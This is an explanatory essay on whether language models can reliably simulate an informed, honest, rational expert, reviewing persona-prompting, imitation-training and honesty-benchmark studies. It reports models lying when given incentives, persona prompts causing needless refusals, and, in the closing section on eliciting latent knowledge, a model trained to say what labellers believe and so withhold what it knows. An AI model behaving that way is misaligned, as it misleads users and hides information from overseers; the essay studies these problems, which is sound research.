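# Can a language model simulate a well-meaning, rational expert, and what would it take to train one that is reliable?

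## What it means for a language model to simulate an expert

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of documents by people of widely varying competence, then adapt it to answer questions, including many that people would otherwise ask a doctor, lawyer or engineer. An expert simulator is a model meant to give the answers that an informed, honest and careful expert would give, matching their substance as well as their style. Whether training can produce a reliable one depends first on what "simulate" means, and then on facts about models and experts.

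A bowling ball and a leaf dropped at the same moment in a vacuum chamber land together. Gravity pulls harder on the ball, but the ball resists acceleration in the same proportion, and there is no air to slow the leaf. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) had a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 complete a story about this demonstration and an onlooker named Pat. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat predicted both would fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat predicted the ball would land first, then added that this was incorrect and explained why.

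"Answering like a physicist" can mean three things here. It can mean sounding like one. The sentence "the ball's greater mass produces a larger gravitational force, so it arrives first" sounds like a physicist but is false. It can also mean predicting what a physicist would say, as the first continuation did. (The second continuation predicted what a layperson would say, including the error.) Or it can mean being right for the same reasons a physicist is right, in which case the answers should stay correct when the question changes. For example, if some air is let back into the chamber, the leaf falls behind the ball, but if the leaf is then replaced with a steel bearing, the difference almost vanishes. A model that has only memorized a sentence about vacuum chambers may well get these variants wrong.

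### How developers train a language model

In pre-training, the first stage, a language model is trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, given those before it, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To generate text, software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. A model at this stage is called a base model. Given a question, it may answer, but it may also continue with more questions, as if the text were an exam paper.

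Predicting text accurately takes more than knowing grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a document that asks for 347 × 28 and begins a worked solution. To continue it accurately, a model has to do something equivalent to multiplication. This is a good reason to think that a model can become competent by learning to predict text. But the model is still trained to match the document, so if the author made an arithmetic mistake, training rewards the model for predicting that mistake.

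Developers then adapt the base model, usually with a mix of three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to reproduce example answers that someone else wrote or chose. Preference training has raters compare alternative answers and pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a person, another model or an automatic check scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to the high-scoring ones. The methods overlap, since a common form of preference training fits a scoring model to the raters' comparisons and then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to score well on it.

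A specialist can contribute at any of these points. Our physicist might write the example answer about the vacuum chamber, pick the better of two drafts, or write a rubric, which is a checklist of criteria for scoring answers. All three are expert labels, but they reward different things. The example answer rewards resemblance to the physicist's text, the choice between drafts rewards the physicist's approval, and the rubric rewards whatever its criteria happen to capture.

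### One model, many authors

A base model that has learned from many authors can continue a text as any of them. *Simulators* (2022), an influential essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, builds on this observation. It argues that the trained network resembles a set of physical laws more than a person, because the network determines how a scene unfolds and produces the characters in it, with their apparent knowledge and motives. These characters are now commonly called personas. The essay's most relevant claim here is that training makes a base model realistic rather than correct, so the model predicts human errors where people are likely to make them.

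Predicting text well can require estimating who wrote it, as a toy case from Andreas shows. In an encyclopedia, a third of the authors believe a set of propositions A, a third believe a different set B, and a third believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has one author, whose type is not labelled. Suppose, for simplicity, that the sets are equally large and do not overlap. An A-only author is then twice as likely as a believe-everything author to write any particular A proposition, so each one that appears doubles the odds in favour of the A-only author. After five in a row the odds are 32 to 1, and a model needs an estimate of who is writing to predict the sixth proposition well.

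Andreas trained a small neural network on 10,000 such articles. A linear readout of its internal state at the fifth token recovered the author's type with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for A-type articles made the network produce A-type text 89% of the time. The network's articles contradicted one another, as the encyclopedia's did, but a single article could keep to one author's beliefs.

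The evidence from real text is weaker because real text is much messier. Andreas cites an experiment that tested models of GPT-3's generation on TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. An introduction that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised the share of truthful answers from roughly 38% to 58%, and one full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. Neither introduction contained facts relevant to the questions, so the gain must have come from answers the models could already produce. Even with the Professor Smith introduction, about 42% of the answers were untruthful.

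*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a language model is less committed to a single character than an actor is, and compares it to a player in a game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a model that has not recorded an object anywhere generates each reply to fit the previous ones. If the user regenerates the reply that reveals the object, the model may name a different one that fits equally well. By the same logic, a request for "an expert" selects a range of possible experts, some better than others, and this range narrows as the conversation proceeds.

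A text predictor might achieve the third reading, being right for the expert's reasons, if it simulated how the expert reasons. *Taming Simulators* (Bereska and Gavves, 2023) offers the optimistic hypothesis that, with strong enough optimisation, a text predictor will simulate the processes that caused the text. If so, a sufficiently good predictor of physicists would have to do physics. The condition is demanding because, as Andreas notes, networks of this type perform a bounded computation for each token, while planning and search can require far more. Writing out intermediate steps helps, but it uses up space in the context. An author's text may also depend on observations that the text doesn't mention. And a model that did simulate the process perfectly would still reproduce the author's mistakes.

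Researchers also disagree somewhat about how later training changes a simulator. Shanahan and colleagues limit their account to base models and consider it unclear whether it holds after fine-tuning. Bereska and Gavves think reinforcement learning can turn a simulator into an agent with specific goals, whereas Marks and colleagues think later training mainly refines one persona, the Assistant, from those the model can already simulate.

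### Knowledge, good will and rationality

The persona worth simulating is a good-willed, rational expert, who must meet three separate conditions. First, the expert knows the relevant truths or has the means to find them. For a model, this includes parametric knowledge, which it can recall from its weights, and anything it can look up. Second, the expert has good will, and so tries to leave the questioner better informed, says what they believe is true, and does not hide inconvenient facts. Third, the expert is rational, and so weighs evidence properly, keeps their confidence in line with it, and does not give incompatible answers to the same question when it is worded differently.

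People often meet some of these conditions but not others. A shrewd salesman may know his product thoroughly but lack good will. A conscientious family doctor may not know the latest results on a rare disease. A sincere, well-informed crank still reasons badly. There is no obvious reason to expect that training a model to meet one condition will make it meet the others.

Reliability means meeting all three on new questions, including questions about topics absent from the training examples, questions that put familiar topics in unfamiliar wording, and questions where a false answer would please somebody. A high score on questions that closely resemble the training set is weak evidence of reliability.

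### Truthful and honest

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if what it states is true, and honest if what it states matches what it believes. Shanahan and colleagues give an example in which the two differ. A model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup, and which has no access to newer information, names France as the reigning champion. The statement is false, but it resembles a good-faith mistake because it agrees with everything the model has stored.

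Evans and colleagues prefer truthfulness to honesty as a standard for regulation because an evaluator can compare a statement with the world without first settling what it means for a machine to believe something. They also point out that when false statements are advantageous, a rule requiring only honesty favours systems that come to believe them. But a truthfulness test also measures knowledge, so in a study of good will, a better-informed model looks more virtuous.

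In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tried to measure honesty separately from accuracy. They asked each model about a fact several times in neutral terms and counted a consistent answer as its belief. They then put the model in a situation that encouraged a false statement, such as drafting material for an organisation with something to hide, and recorded a lie when its statement contradicted that belief. Among the ten models in their main table, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, training compute correlated strongly with accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60).

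When a model writes a misleading press release on request, the reader receives a claim that the same model would contradict if asked neutrally. For an expert simulator, this matters more than whether the model is lying or playing a part. Ren and colleagues excluded obviously fictional settings to separate the two, but the line is hard to draw, and their automated scoring agreed with hand labels in only 86.4% of the cases they checked.

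Scores for particular models go out of date quickly, but accuracy and honesty have remained distinct. On the same benchmark, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives an honesty score of 88.3% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b and about 45% for Code World Model, so low scores are not inevitable. *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of models for government use in Dutch, found that GPT-5 scored highest on factuality (0.76) and lowest on honesty (0.14), while the older GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty. Across all the models in that evaluation, honesty tended to rise slightly with factuality, so accuracy doesn't guarantee honesty or work against it.

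Epistemic honesty, a stricter notion, requires speakers to assert only as much as they can justify. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) points out that accuracy benchmarks cannot detect this quality and select against it, because they give no credit for "I do not know." Epistemic honesty requires rationality as well as good will, because a speaker has to judge the strength of the evidence before reporting it candidly. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the statements turn out right, measures part of this quality.

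### Five test situations

An ideal expert simulator should act differently depending on who knows the answer. In the table, "knows" means being able to produce the correct answer and support it.

| Situation | Example | What an ideal expert simulator does |
|---|---|---|
| Both expert and model know | The ball and the leaf in a vacuum | Gives the answer and the reason, without needless hedging |
| Only the expert knows | A result from after the model's training text ends | Admits the gap, then looks the answer up or refers the question to someone who knows |
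| Only the model knows | A finding from a field the specialist does not follow | Gives the true answer, with evidence that the specialist can check |
| Neither knows | The winner of a World Cup not yet played | Says that the answer is unknown, and gives probabilities and their basis |
| Experts share a false belief | Stomach ulcers before the 1980s, which most doctors blamed on stress and acid, overlooking a bacterium | Reports the consensus as a consensus, and says where the evidence points and how strongly |

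A model that only predicts what an expert would say does well when both have learned the answer. It also does well when neither has, provided the expert would admit not knowing. When only the expert has learned the answer, an accurate prediction would be valuable, but the model cannot make one and may instead produce a guess that sounds like an expert's answer. An accurate prediction omits the correct answer when only the model has learned it, and repeats any error that experts share.

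However, an ideal simulator can depart from the consensus only if the evidence available to it gives it grounds to. A model with only the medical textbooks of 1975 should have given the textbook answer about ulcers, with no more confidence than the studies behind it justified.

Training towards the right-hand column is difficult in practice because a specialist who marks answers sees only whether the model agrees with them. A disagreement looks much the same whether the model is wrong, the model knows something the specialist doesn't, or the whole profession is mistaken. Evans and colleagues give the extreme example of a hunter-gatherer who has to judge the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. As long as models know less than specialists, siding with the specialist will usually be correct, but it will penalise the model when the model was right. Telling these cases apart takes evidence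 from outside the disagreement, such as an experiment, a proof or a later outcome.

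## Sounding like an expert and knowing what an expert knows

A specialist can check a model's answer against what they know. Most people who ask a model a question can't, which is usually why they asked, so they judge the answer partly by how it sounds. Readers can recognize an expert's manner, such as technical vocabulary, orderly structure and a confident tone, without knowing the subject, but it takes expert knowledge to keep giving correct answers when the question changes.

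In people, sounding like an expert is reasonable evidence of knowledge, because someone who talks fluently about heart drugs has usually spent years learning about them. The evidence is weaker for a language model. Physicists sound like physicists in every paragraph they write, while a particular fact may appear in only a few documents, so a model trained to predict text gets far more practice at sounding like a physicist than at recalling the fact.

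In one example from *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) asked Mistral-7B, a small open model, for the probability that two dice total at least 3. Only one of the 36 outcomes (a pair of ones) totals less than 3, so the answer is 35/36, and the model gave it. When the prompt also told the model to be a mathematics expert, it wrote that nine outcomes total less than 3.

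Some tests measure whether a model sounds like an expert but not whether it knows what the expert knows. In a blind recognition test, a reader sees several unlabelled answers and tries to pick the one that the expert wrote. This measures resemblance, so readers may accept a false answer that the expert might plausibly have written and reject a true one in the wrong voice. Ratings by non-specialists have much the same weakness, since raters can only reward what they can notice.

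Tests of content are a better way to measure what a model knows. An evaluator can compare answers with a key, check each claim against a source, or alter the question and see whether the answer changes as it should. Answer keys are inexpensive and objective, but they only suit questions with short, settled answers. Multiple-choice tests also list the correct answer among the options, so the model doesn't have to produce it unaided.

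### Training on one expert's works

In *Creating a large language model of a philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser tested whether people could tell an expert's answers from those of a model trained to imitate him. In March 2022 they fine-tuned GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, about three million tokens. They then asked both Dennett and the model ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, free will and God.

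Dennett's answers ran from 40 to 122 words. For each question, the researchers collected four answers from the model without selecting for quality. They discarded answers that were more than five words shorter than Dennett's. They also discarded one answer because it described Dennett in the third person and another because it might have caused offence.

Participants saw the five answers to each question and tried to pick Dennett's, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The researchers predicted that experts on Dennett's work would succeed at least 80% of the time, but the 25 experts, most of whom had read over a thousand pages of Dennett, averaged 51%. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog averaged 48%. Another 98 people, recruited online and mostly without training in philosophy, tried to pick the answer by "the actual human philosopher" and averaged 24%, which is statistically indistinguishable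 from guessing.

On average, the experts mistook each machine answer for Dennett's only about 12% of the time, because their wrong choices were spread across four machine answers per question. The model therefore didn't pass for Dennett half the time. The experts also rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how much it resembled something Dennett might say, and gave his own answers 3.73 on average and the machine's 2.34. They noticed a difference overall, but often couldn't pick out Dennett's answer to a particular question.

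Some of the cues participants picked up were purely stylistic. They did best on two questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, with success rates of 80% and 76%. Some participants noticed that Dennett had called them "Dave" and "Jerry"; the model mostly used surnames. This difference is a good clue to who wrote an answer, but it isn't evidence that the answer is right.

They did worst on the question of whether anyone could build a robot with beliefs. Only five of the 25 picked Dennett's answer, in which he joked that the best way is still to have a baby. Eleven picked a machine answer in which some existing robots have beliefs, which fits one reading of Dennett's early work. Dennett later told the researchers that he wished he had added a sentence to his answer. A search for shared strings of six or more words found only 21 matches between the model's answers and the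 training text, most of them stock phrases, so the model had not simply copied him.

None of this measures correctness. Philosophers disagree about whether robots could have beliefs, so there was no answer key, and the researchers asked who had written an answer, not whether it was true. In one machine answer, "Dennett" says he is working on a book called *Freedom Evolves*, which will appear next year. The book came out in 2003. Dennett might plausibly have written that sentence in 2002, but it was false by the time of the experiment, and one expert picked the answer as his.

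The study shows that the value of a recognition test depends heavily on who takes it. The experts gave one of their two lowest ratings, 1.20, to a machine answer that called consciousness one of the great unmeasured forces in the universe. The online participants, who rated how much each answer sounded like a real philosopher, gave it 3.59, higher than their 3.11 average for Dennett's own answers. Schwitzgebel and colleagues warn that some of the model's answers were far from anything Dennett would endorse, and that a student could easily mistake them for his views.

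### Training on a stronger model's answers

When questions have settled answers, researchers can directly compare a model's manner with its knowledge. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training small open models to reproduce answers from ChatGPT, a considerably more knowledgeable model. Developers call it distillation when a weaker "student" model learns from the output of a stronger "teacher". It resembles training on a human expert's answers, except that the examples are much cheaper.

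The training data consisted of about 50,000 conversations that users had posted online and some 37,000 examples from other public sources. The students were GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters (weights), and two versions of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion and 13 billion. About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the students' answers as at least as good as ChatGPT's.

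But the models' scores on Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions, fell after the imitation training. The smaller LLaMA model dropped from 17% to 10%, and the larger one from 20% to 15%. ChatGPT scored 31%.

Training on more imitation data made the model's style more like ChatGPT's without making its answers more accurate. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA model did too 13% of the time. This rose to 50% after training on 20 million tokens of imitation data and to 81% after 150 million, almost as high as the 83% agreement between two separate ChatGPT answers to the same prompt. Accuracy on tests of factual knowledge, general knowledge and coding stayed flat or fell, and the crowd workers' ratings soon stopped rising. Starting from a larger base model did improve accuracy.

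In one case the researchers asked both models how a newer reinforcement learning algorithm improves on an older one, REINFORCE. ChatGPT explained that the newer algorithm adds a "critic", a second network that estimates how good a situation is. The student's answer had the same layout, with an introduction, a list and a summary, but it said that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action. REINFORCE has no critic, which is the main difference between the two algorithms. A rater who doesn't know them could easily miss the error.

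The drop in scores on Natural Questions may overstate the damage. The test gives credit only for an exact match with the reference answer, so a model trained to reply in chatty paragraphs can lose marks even when its reply contains the right answer. Gudibande and colleagues suspect that scores fell because the conversational training data didn't match the tests. But this mismatch explains less well why the models didn't improve on any benchmark they tried, and it doesn't explain false statements like the one about REINFORCE.

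Narrower training worked better. Training the two LLaMA models instead on 6,000 generated short question-and-answer pairs in the style of Natural Questions raised their scores to 22% and 27%. Imitation can raise factual scores when the examples closely resemble the test. Some of the gain probably came from learning the expected format, and a gain on trivia about films and football clubs is no reason to expect better answers about medicine.

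Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, which here used about a thousand times more text than fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express that knowledge. If so, copying a better-informed teacher may even teach a model to guess. They acknowledge that larger and more varied example sets, or reinforcement learning with the teacher as a judge, might work better than what they tried.

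This is now an old result about small models. Developers have since distilled long worked solutions as well as chat answers, and there is some indirect evidence of how well this works. The models Hu and colleagues tested included a small Qwen model and a small Llama model trained on output from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. With no persona in the prompt, these two scored 52.6% and 53.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, while ordinary chat models from the same families scored 71.7% and 68.4%. The distilled models also refused none of the harmful requests in three safety tests, while the ordinary models refused more than half on average. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the distillation data, which was largely reasoning, code and science and contained no safety examples.

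That would fit the older finding that student models learn what the examples cover and little else. But the distilled and ordinary models differ in more than one part of their training, so the comparison isn't controlled, and a multiple-choice exam may not suit a model trained to reason at length. The comparison also doesn't show whether distillation still has this limit with the larger student models and datasets of 2026.

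### Telling a model that it is an expert

Most users who want an expert write a line such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer" at the top of the prompt instead of training a model. Guides from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI recommend such lines. The "Professor Smith" experiment on GPT-3-era models provides some early evidence for the practice.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, December 2025), from a group at the Wharton School, tested the advice on models already trained as assistants. The group used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which people with PhDs in the relevant field score about 65%. They added 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Six models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered each question 25 times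 under each prompt.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt on any model. Matching the expert to the question did not help either. For example, a model told to be a physics expert did no better on physics questions. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert persona, and there were nine significant losses.

The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved on MMLU-Pro with all five expert personas. The engineering expert added 8.9 percentage points, with an uncertainty interval from 3.3 to 14.8. All five comparisons share one baseline, so they are not independent confirmations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. On GPQA Diamond, the only significant improvement came from telling Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was a young child who sometimes mixes things up, which added 9.8 points. With dozens of comparisons, we should expect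 a few odd results like this by chance.

Some personas clearly hurt performance. When the prompt assigned Gemini 2.5 Flash expertise in an unrelated field, the model declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, typically on the ground that it lacked the relevant expertise. This is decent role-play, since a real economist might well decline a question about organic chemistry, but it is a poor way to get answers that the model would otherwise have attempted.

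Hu and colleagues found that even expert personas could lower accuracy. They tested smaller models, mostly with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and wrote each persona at three lengths. In their main comparison, accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest persona and 66.3% with the longest.

Long expert personas improved scores in five of the eight categories on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks that another model marks out of 10. Scores rose by 0.65 for extracting information from a text and 0.60 for explaining science, but fell by 0.65 for coding. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of prompts designed to defeat safety training from 53.2% to 70.9%. Hu and colleagues argue that a persona strengthens what a model learned in later training, such as format, tone and refusal, but interferes with recall of what it learned in pre-training.

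This is a plausible account of the averages, but they sorted the categories after seeing the results. They classed reasoning, which improved, as a task that depends on format, and mathematics, which got worse, as one that depends on recall. The gains in manner were also uneven across models. Matched expert personas left the Qwen model's average MT-Bench score almost unchanged (7.56 without, 7.53 with) and lowered Mistral-7B's from 8.74 to 7.16.

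The drop in MMLU scores also doesn't necessarily mean the model lost knowledge. The Llama model fell from 68.4% to 46.3% with matched experts and to 49.1% with randomly chosen personas, so most of the drop came from having any persona in the prompt. In the social sciences, it fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. MMLU has four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score below that suggests the persona disrupted how the model selected or formatted its answers.

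Hu and colleagues then built PRISM, a system that tries to keep the benefits of expert personas without losing accuracy. It trains an add-on to reproduce persona-style answers only where the model itself had judged them better, and a switch that decides when to use the add-on. On the Qwen model, the switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of safety prompts. MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%, while the MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76. The gains are modest, but they show that a developer can add some expert manner without reducing accuracy.

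### Do larger models benefit?

One objection is that small models may be too weak to make use of an expert role. *Cognitive Enhancement* (Zhuang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It compares results on the same questions with and without an expert-role instruction, using MMLU and MMLU-Redux, a re-checked subset of MMLU. The table gives accuracy in per cent for English prompts.

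| Model | MMLU, bare question | MMLU, expert role | MMLU-Redux, bare question | MMLU-Redux, expert role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 75.6 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 75.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.2 | 78.2 | 76.4 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 82.2 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 84.1 | 85.6 | 83.4 | 85.2 |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1 | 61.8 | 53.9 | 52.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 58.8 | 58.9 | 45.8 | 46.7 |

Within the Qwen3 family, the effect of a role improves with model size, from slightly negative at 4 billion parameters to gains of 1.5 and 1.8 points at 32 billion. Zhuang and colleagues propose that a role helps only when the model correctly represents what such an expert knows. If so, the negative results from small models understate what a current frontier model could gain.

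But the gains are about as large as the effect of incidental changes in wording. When the researchers wrote the same expert role in Chinese, Qwen3-32B scored 83.8% on MMLU, slightly lower than with the question alone, although Qwen models are trained on a great deal of Chinese text. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the expert role from the effect of adding any instruction. Even the largest model did worse with the role in 14 of the 57 subjects, though it did better in 34.

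The two groups also disagree about the effect of adding detail to a persona. Hu and colleagues found that longer personas did more damage, while Zhuang and colleagues found that richer descriptions usually reduced it. In college physics, for example, Qwen3-4B scored 7% below its baseline with a simple role description but matched the baseline with a rich one. But Zhuang and colleagues ran this test only on subjects where the role had already performed badly, and scores picked for being low tend to rise somewhat on a second try, even with the same description.

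No study discussed here has used an answer key to measure how expert personas affect the accuracy of any leading model of 2026. Based on current evidence, I expect a small gain at most, but the trend with model size is a reason to run the test.

### Open-ended tasks

Multiple-choice tests may also miss some of what makes experts useful. A cardiologist has to answer patients without a list of options, and much of her value is in raising things they didn't think to ask about. Studies of open-ended answers can capture this, but they rely on other models as judges.

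Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions across six fields, with and without expert roles. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them. With the best-matched roles, scores for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, but scores for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55 and scores for accuracy fell slightly, from 4.05 to 4.01.

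Expert roles hardly changed the overall scores, but their effect depended on the type of question. They did slightly better on requests for advice, especially in medicine and psychology, where caution and structure are useful in themselves. The plain prompt did better on requests for an explanation, such as how raising interest rates brings down inflation. Xiao and colleagues observe that the role-prompted answers were longer and had more caveats and jargon.

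In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) used newer models and more realistic requests. They collected real conversations in which users had assigned the model a role, and wrote a second version of each request without the role. They added the same checkable instructions to both versions, such as to write exactly eight sentences or to use no commas. A simulated user then continued each conversation for up to five exchanges. A program checked whether the model followed these instructions, and a large Qwen model judged most of the rest against checklists.

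The table shows how much the role changed each score, in percentage points of its scale. A negative number in the last column means more specifics that nothing in the conversation supports, such as statistics, named studies or web links.

| Model | Instruction-following | Judged expert depth | Non-fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | −24.53 | +19.81 | −2.45 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −26.95 | +18.45 | −1.60 |
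| Qwen3.5-35B | −27.06 | +19.61 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.93 | +19.27 | −0.67 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.06 | +7.70 | +0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −16.97 | −0.22 | −0.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.29 | +10.54 | −1.59 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.14 | +1.02 | −0.84 |

The loss of instruction-following is the best-supported result because it appears in all eight models and doesn't depend on a judge. The models mostly followed instructions about an answer's format, such as giving it a title, but broke those that constrained its content, such as word limits and forbidden words. Ji and colleagues suggest that the tendency to write like the expert competes with what the user asked for.

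Ji and colleagues' evidence that personas increase unsupported specifics is weaker than their abstract suggests. The changes are small, and the largest fall is 2.45 points. Two of the Qwen models show no significant change, and GPT-5.4 shows a small but statistically significant improvement. In the Qwen family, the effect disappeared when they adjusted for answer length.

Personas look worse on a second measure, in which a judge saw both answers side by side. For six of the models, the judge favoured the persona's answer on this criterion only 22% to 36% of the time. The comparison does not show how much worse the answers were, and it left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The most likely explanation is that a model playing an expert writes more, and so has more chances to include a detail it cannot support. This suggests that asking for a shorter answer would help, although a reader who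 acts on an invented statistic can be harmed whatever the reason for it. The measure also counts a correct statistic against the model if the answer gives no source for it.

The gains in expert depth are also smaller than they first appear. Adjusting for answer length cut the gain in the Qwen family from 0.97 to 0.36 on the five-point scale. When judges from four model families scored the same 200 pairs of answers, all four found some gain, but it ranged from 0.37 with a Gemini judge to 0.05 with Claude Opus 4.8. Three human annotators agreed closely with the main judge on this item, so the checklists do measure something people can see.

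It is unclear whether the persona made the answers more correct, because the judges disagreed. The Qwen and Gemini judges scored domain correctness slightly higher with the persona, and the GPT and Claude judges scored it slightly lower.

But a persona can also add substance. One user had asked for a way to detect and prevent sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The plain prompt produced a generic plan for building a predictive model. With the words "as a data scientist" added, the answer included a warning that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury because the brain may swell. The model could evidently have made this point without the persona, so a role can change which parts of its knowledge a model uses. Ji and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their argument, so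 it doesn't show how often this happens.

### Why playing ignorant costs more than playing expert gains

The same mechanism may explain an asymmetry in the Wharton results, where some personas lowered accuracy but expert personas generally didn't raise it. On GPQA Diamond, o4-mini did worse than its baseline when the prompt cast it as a layperson, a young child or a toddler, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler.

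A simple calculation shows why this need not follow. Suppose a language model can work out the answers to a share *k* of the questions on a four-option test, but with a given persona it does so for only a share *u* of those questions. It guesses on the rest, and a quarter of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is *ku* + (1 − *ku*)/4.

Suppose *k* is 60%. The developer has already trained the assistant to be as helpful and correct as possible, so *u* starts high, say at 95%, and accuracy is about 68%. A perfect expert persona would raise *u* to 100% and accuracy to 70%, a gain too small for most of these studies to detect reliably. A toddler persona that cut *u* to 50% would lower accuracy to about 48%. To exceed 70%, the model would have to know more, and telling it "You are a world-class physicist" doesn't teach it any physics.

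This would also explain why the Professor Smith prompt did so much better than the Wharton expert prompts. A model trained only to continue text often repeats a popular misconception even when it could have given the true answer. Its *u* on TruthfulQA was therefore low, and putting a careful professor in the prompt could raise it.

The model doesn't account for personas that distract a small language model from the question, as seems to have happened to Llama, or that prompt a large one to reason more carefully and so raise *k* itself. It also treats *u* as a single number, whereas an assistant may use its knowledge fully on an exam question and much less fully when someone asks for a plan, as in the sepsis case. Expert personas probably help most with such requests, where the user has not spelled out what a specialist would consider.

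## Predicting what an expert would say and saying what is true

Suppose that training on expert answers worked perfectly, so that a model could predict what a specialist would write in reply to any question. It would have to be very knowledgeable, because specialists are usually right and it could hardly predict their answers otherwise. But it would still not be a perfect source of truth, for the following reasons:

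1. Training rewards the model for matching the recorded answer.
2. Some recorded answers are wrong, and others leave out something that the specialist didn't know.
3. On some of these questions, the model could give a better answer by drawing on other things it has learned.
4. On those questions, therefore, training rewards the model for giving the worse answer.

The argument applies only to errors that the model can predict. If one specialist in ten makes a random mistake, the best prediction gives the correct answer a probability of about 90%. A model that always gives the most probable answer will be right, and will do better than the average specialist. But if nine in ten make the same mistake, the model will make it too.

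Stomach ulcers before the 1980s fit this second pattern. Suppose a model in 1975 had been trained on the textbooks and on enough scattered reports of bacteria in stomach tissue to infer that infection was a plausible cause. Every gastroenterologist who labelled its training data would have given the textbook answer. More labels would only have made the model more confident in the wrong answer, and training would have penalised it for mentioning the bacteria.

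The argument also applies when only the model has the information needed to answer. Say a patient asks whether a herbal supplement is safe with a heart drug, and the model has learned of a dangerous interaction from a pharmacology paper. The cardiologist who writes the training answer hasn't read the paper and says she knows of no interaction. Her answer is honest and reasonably careful, so a check for sloppy labels wouldn't catch it, but a model that learns to copy her leaves out the warning.

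The first premise fails when training scores answers against outside evidence instead of an expert's opinion. But people often consult experts when nobody has such evidence at hand.

### Answering honestly and predicting the labeller

Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) posed a sharper version of the problem in 2021. He imagined an AI that developers train both to do a task, such as making money, and to answer questions about the world. If the AI buys a stock because it has inferred from a series of meetings between executives that a merger is coming, its owner would want to know about both. To train the AI to answer questions, people write answers to those they can answer reliably, and the AI learns to reproduce what they wrote.

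Christiano describes two policies, or rules for answering, that the model might learn. The intended policy answers honestly, using everything the model has learned about the world. The instrumental policy gives the answer it predicts the labeller would give. He calls it instrumental because it gives good answers only as a means to a good score. Training on ratings instead of written answers doesn't rule out the instrumental policy, since a model can also predict what raters will approve of.

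Both policies give the same answer whenever the labeller is right, so even a large number of correct labels can't distinguish them. Their answers can differ when the labeller has been fooled or couldn't have worked out the answer. Suppose the model infers from video footage that somebody is about to blackmail Alice, and is then asked about her evening. Under the intended policy it mentions the blackmail, while under the instrumental policy it says she will take the train home, because a person watching the footage would say that.

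Labelling mistakes favour a model that says what the questioner believes over one that tells the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) points out that after a single wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, while "say what the questioner believes" still does. If each question has two possible answers and both policies put 99% on the one they favour, then each mistake that the second policy predicts is 99 times as probable under that policy as under the truthful one. Ten such mistakes favour the second policy by a factor of about 10²⁰, even among many thousands of correct labels, which both policies predict equally well. Real training doesn't weigh evidence this neatly, but this calculation suggests that reducing the error rate from 5% to 1% would not be enough.

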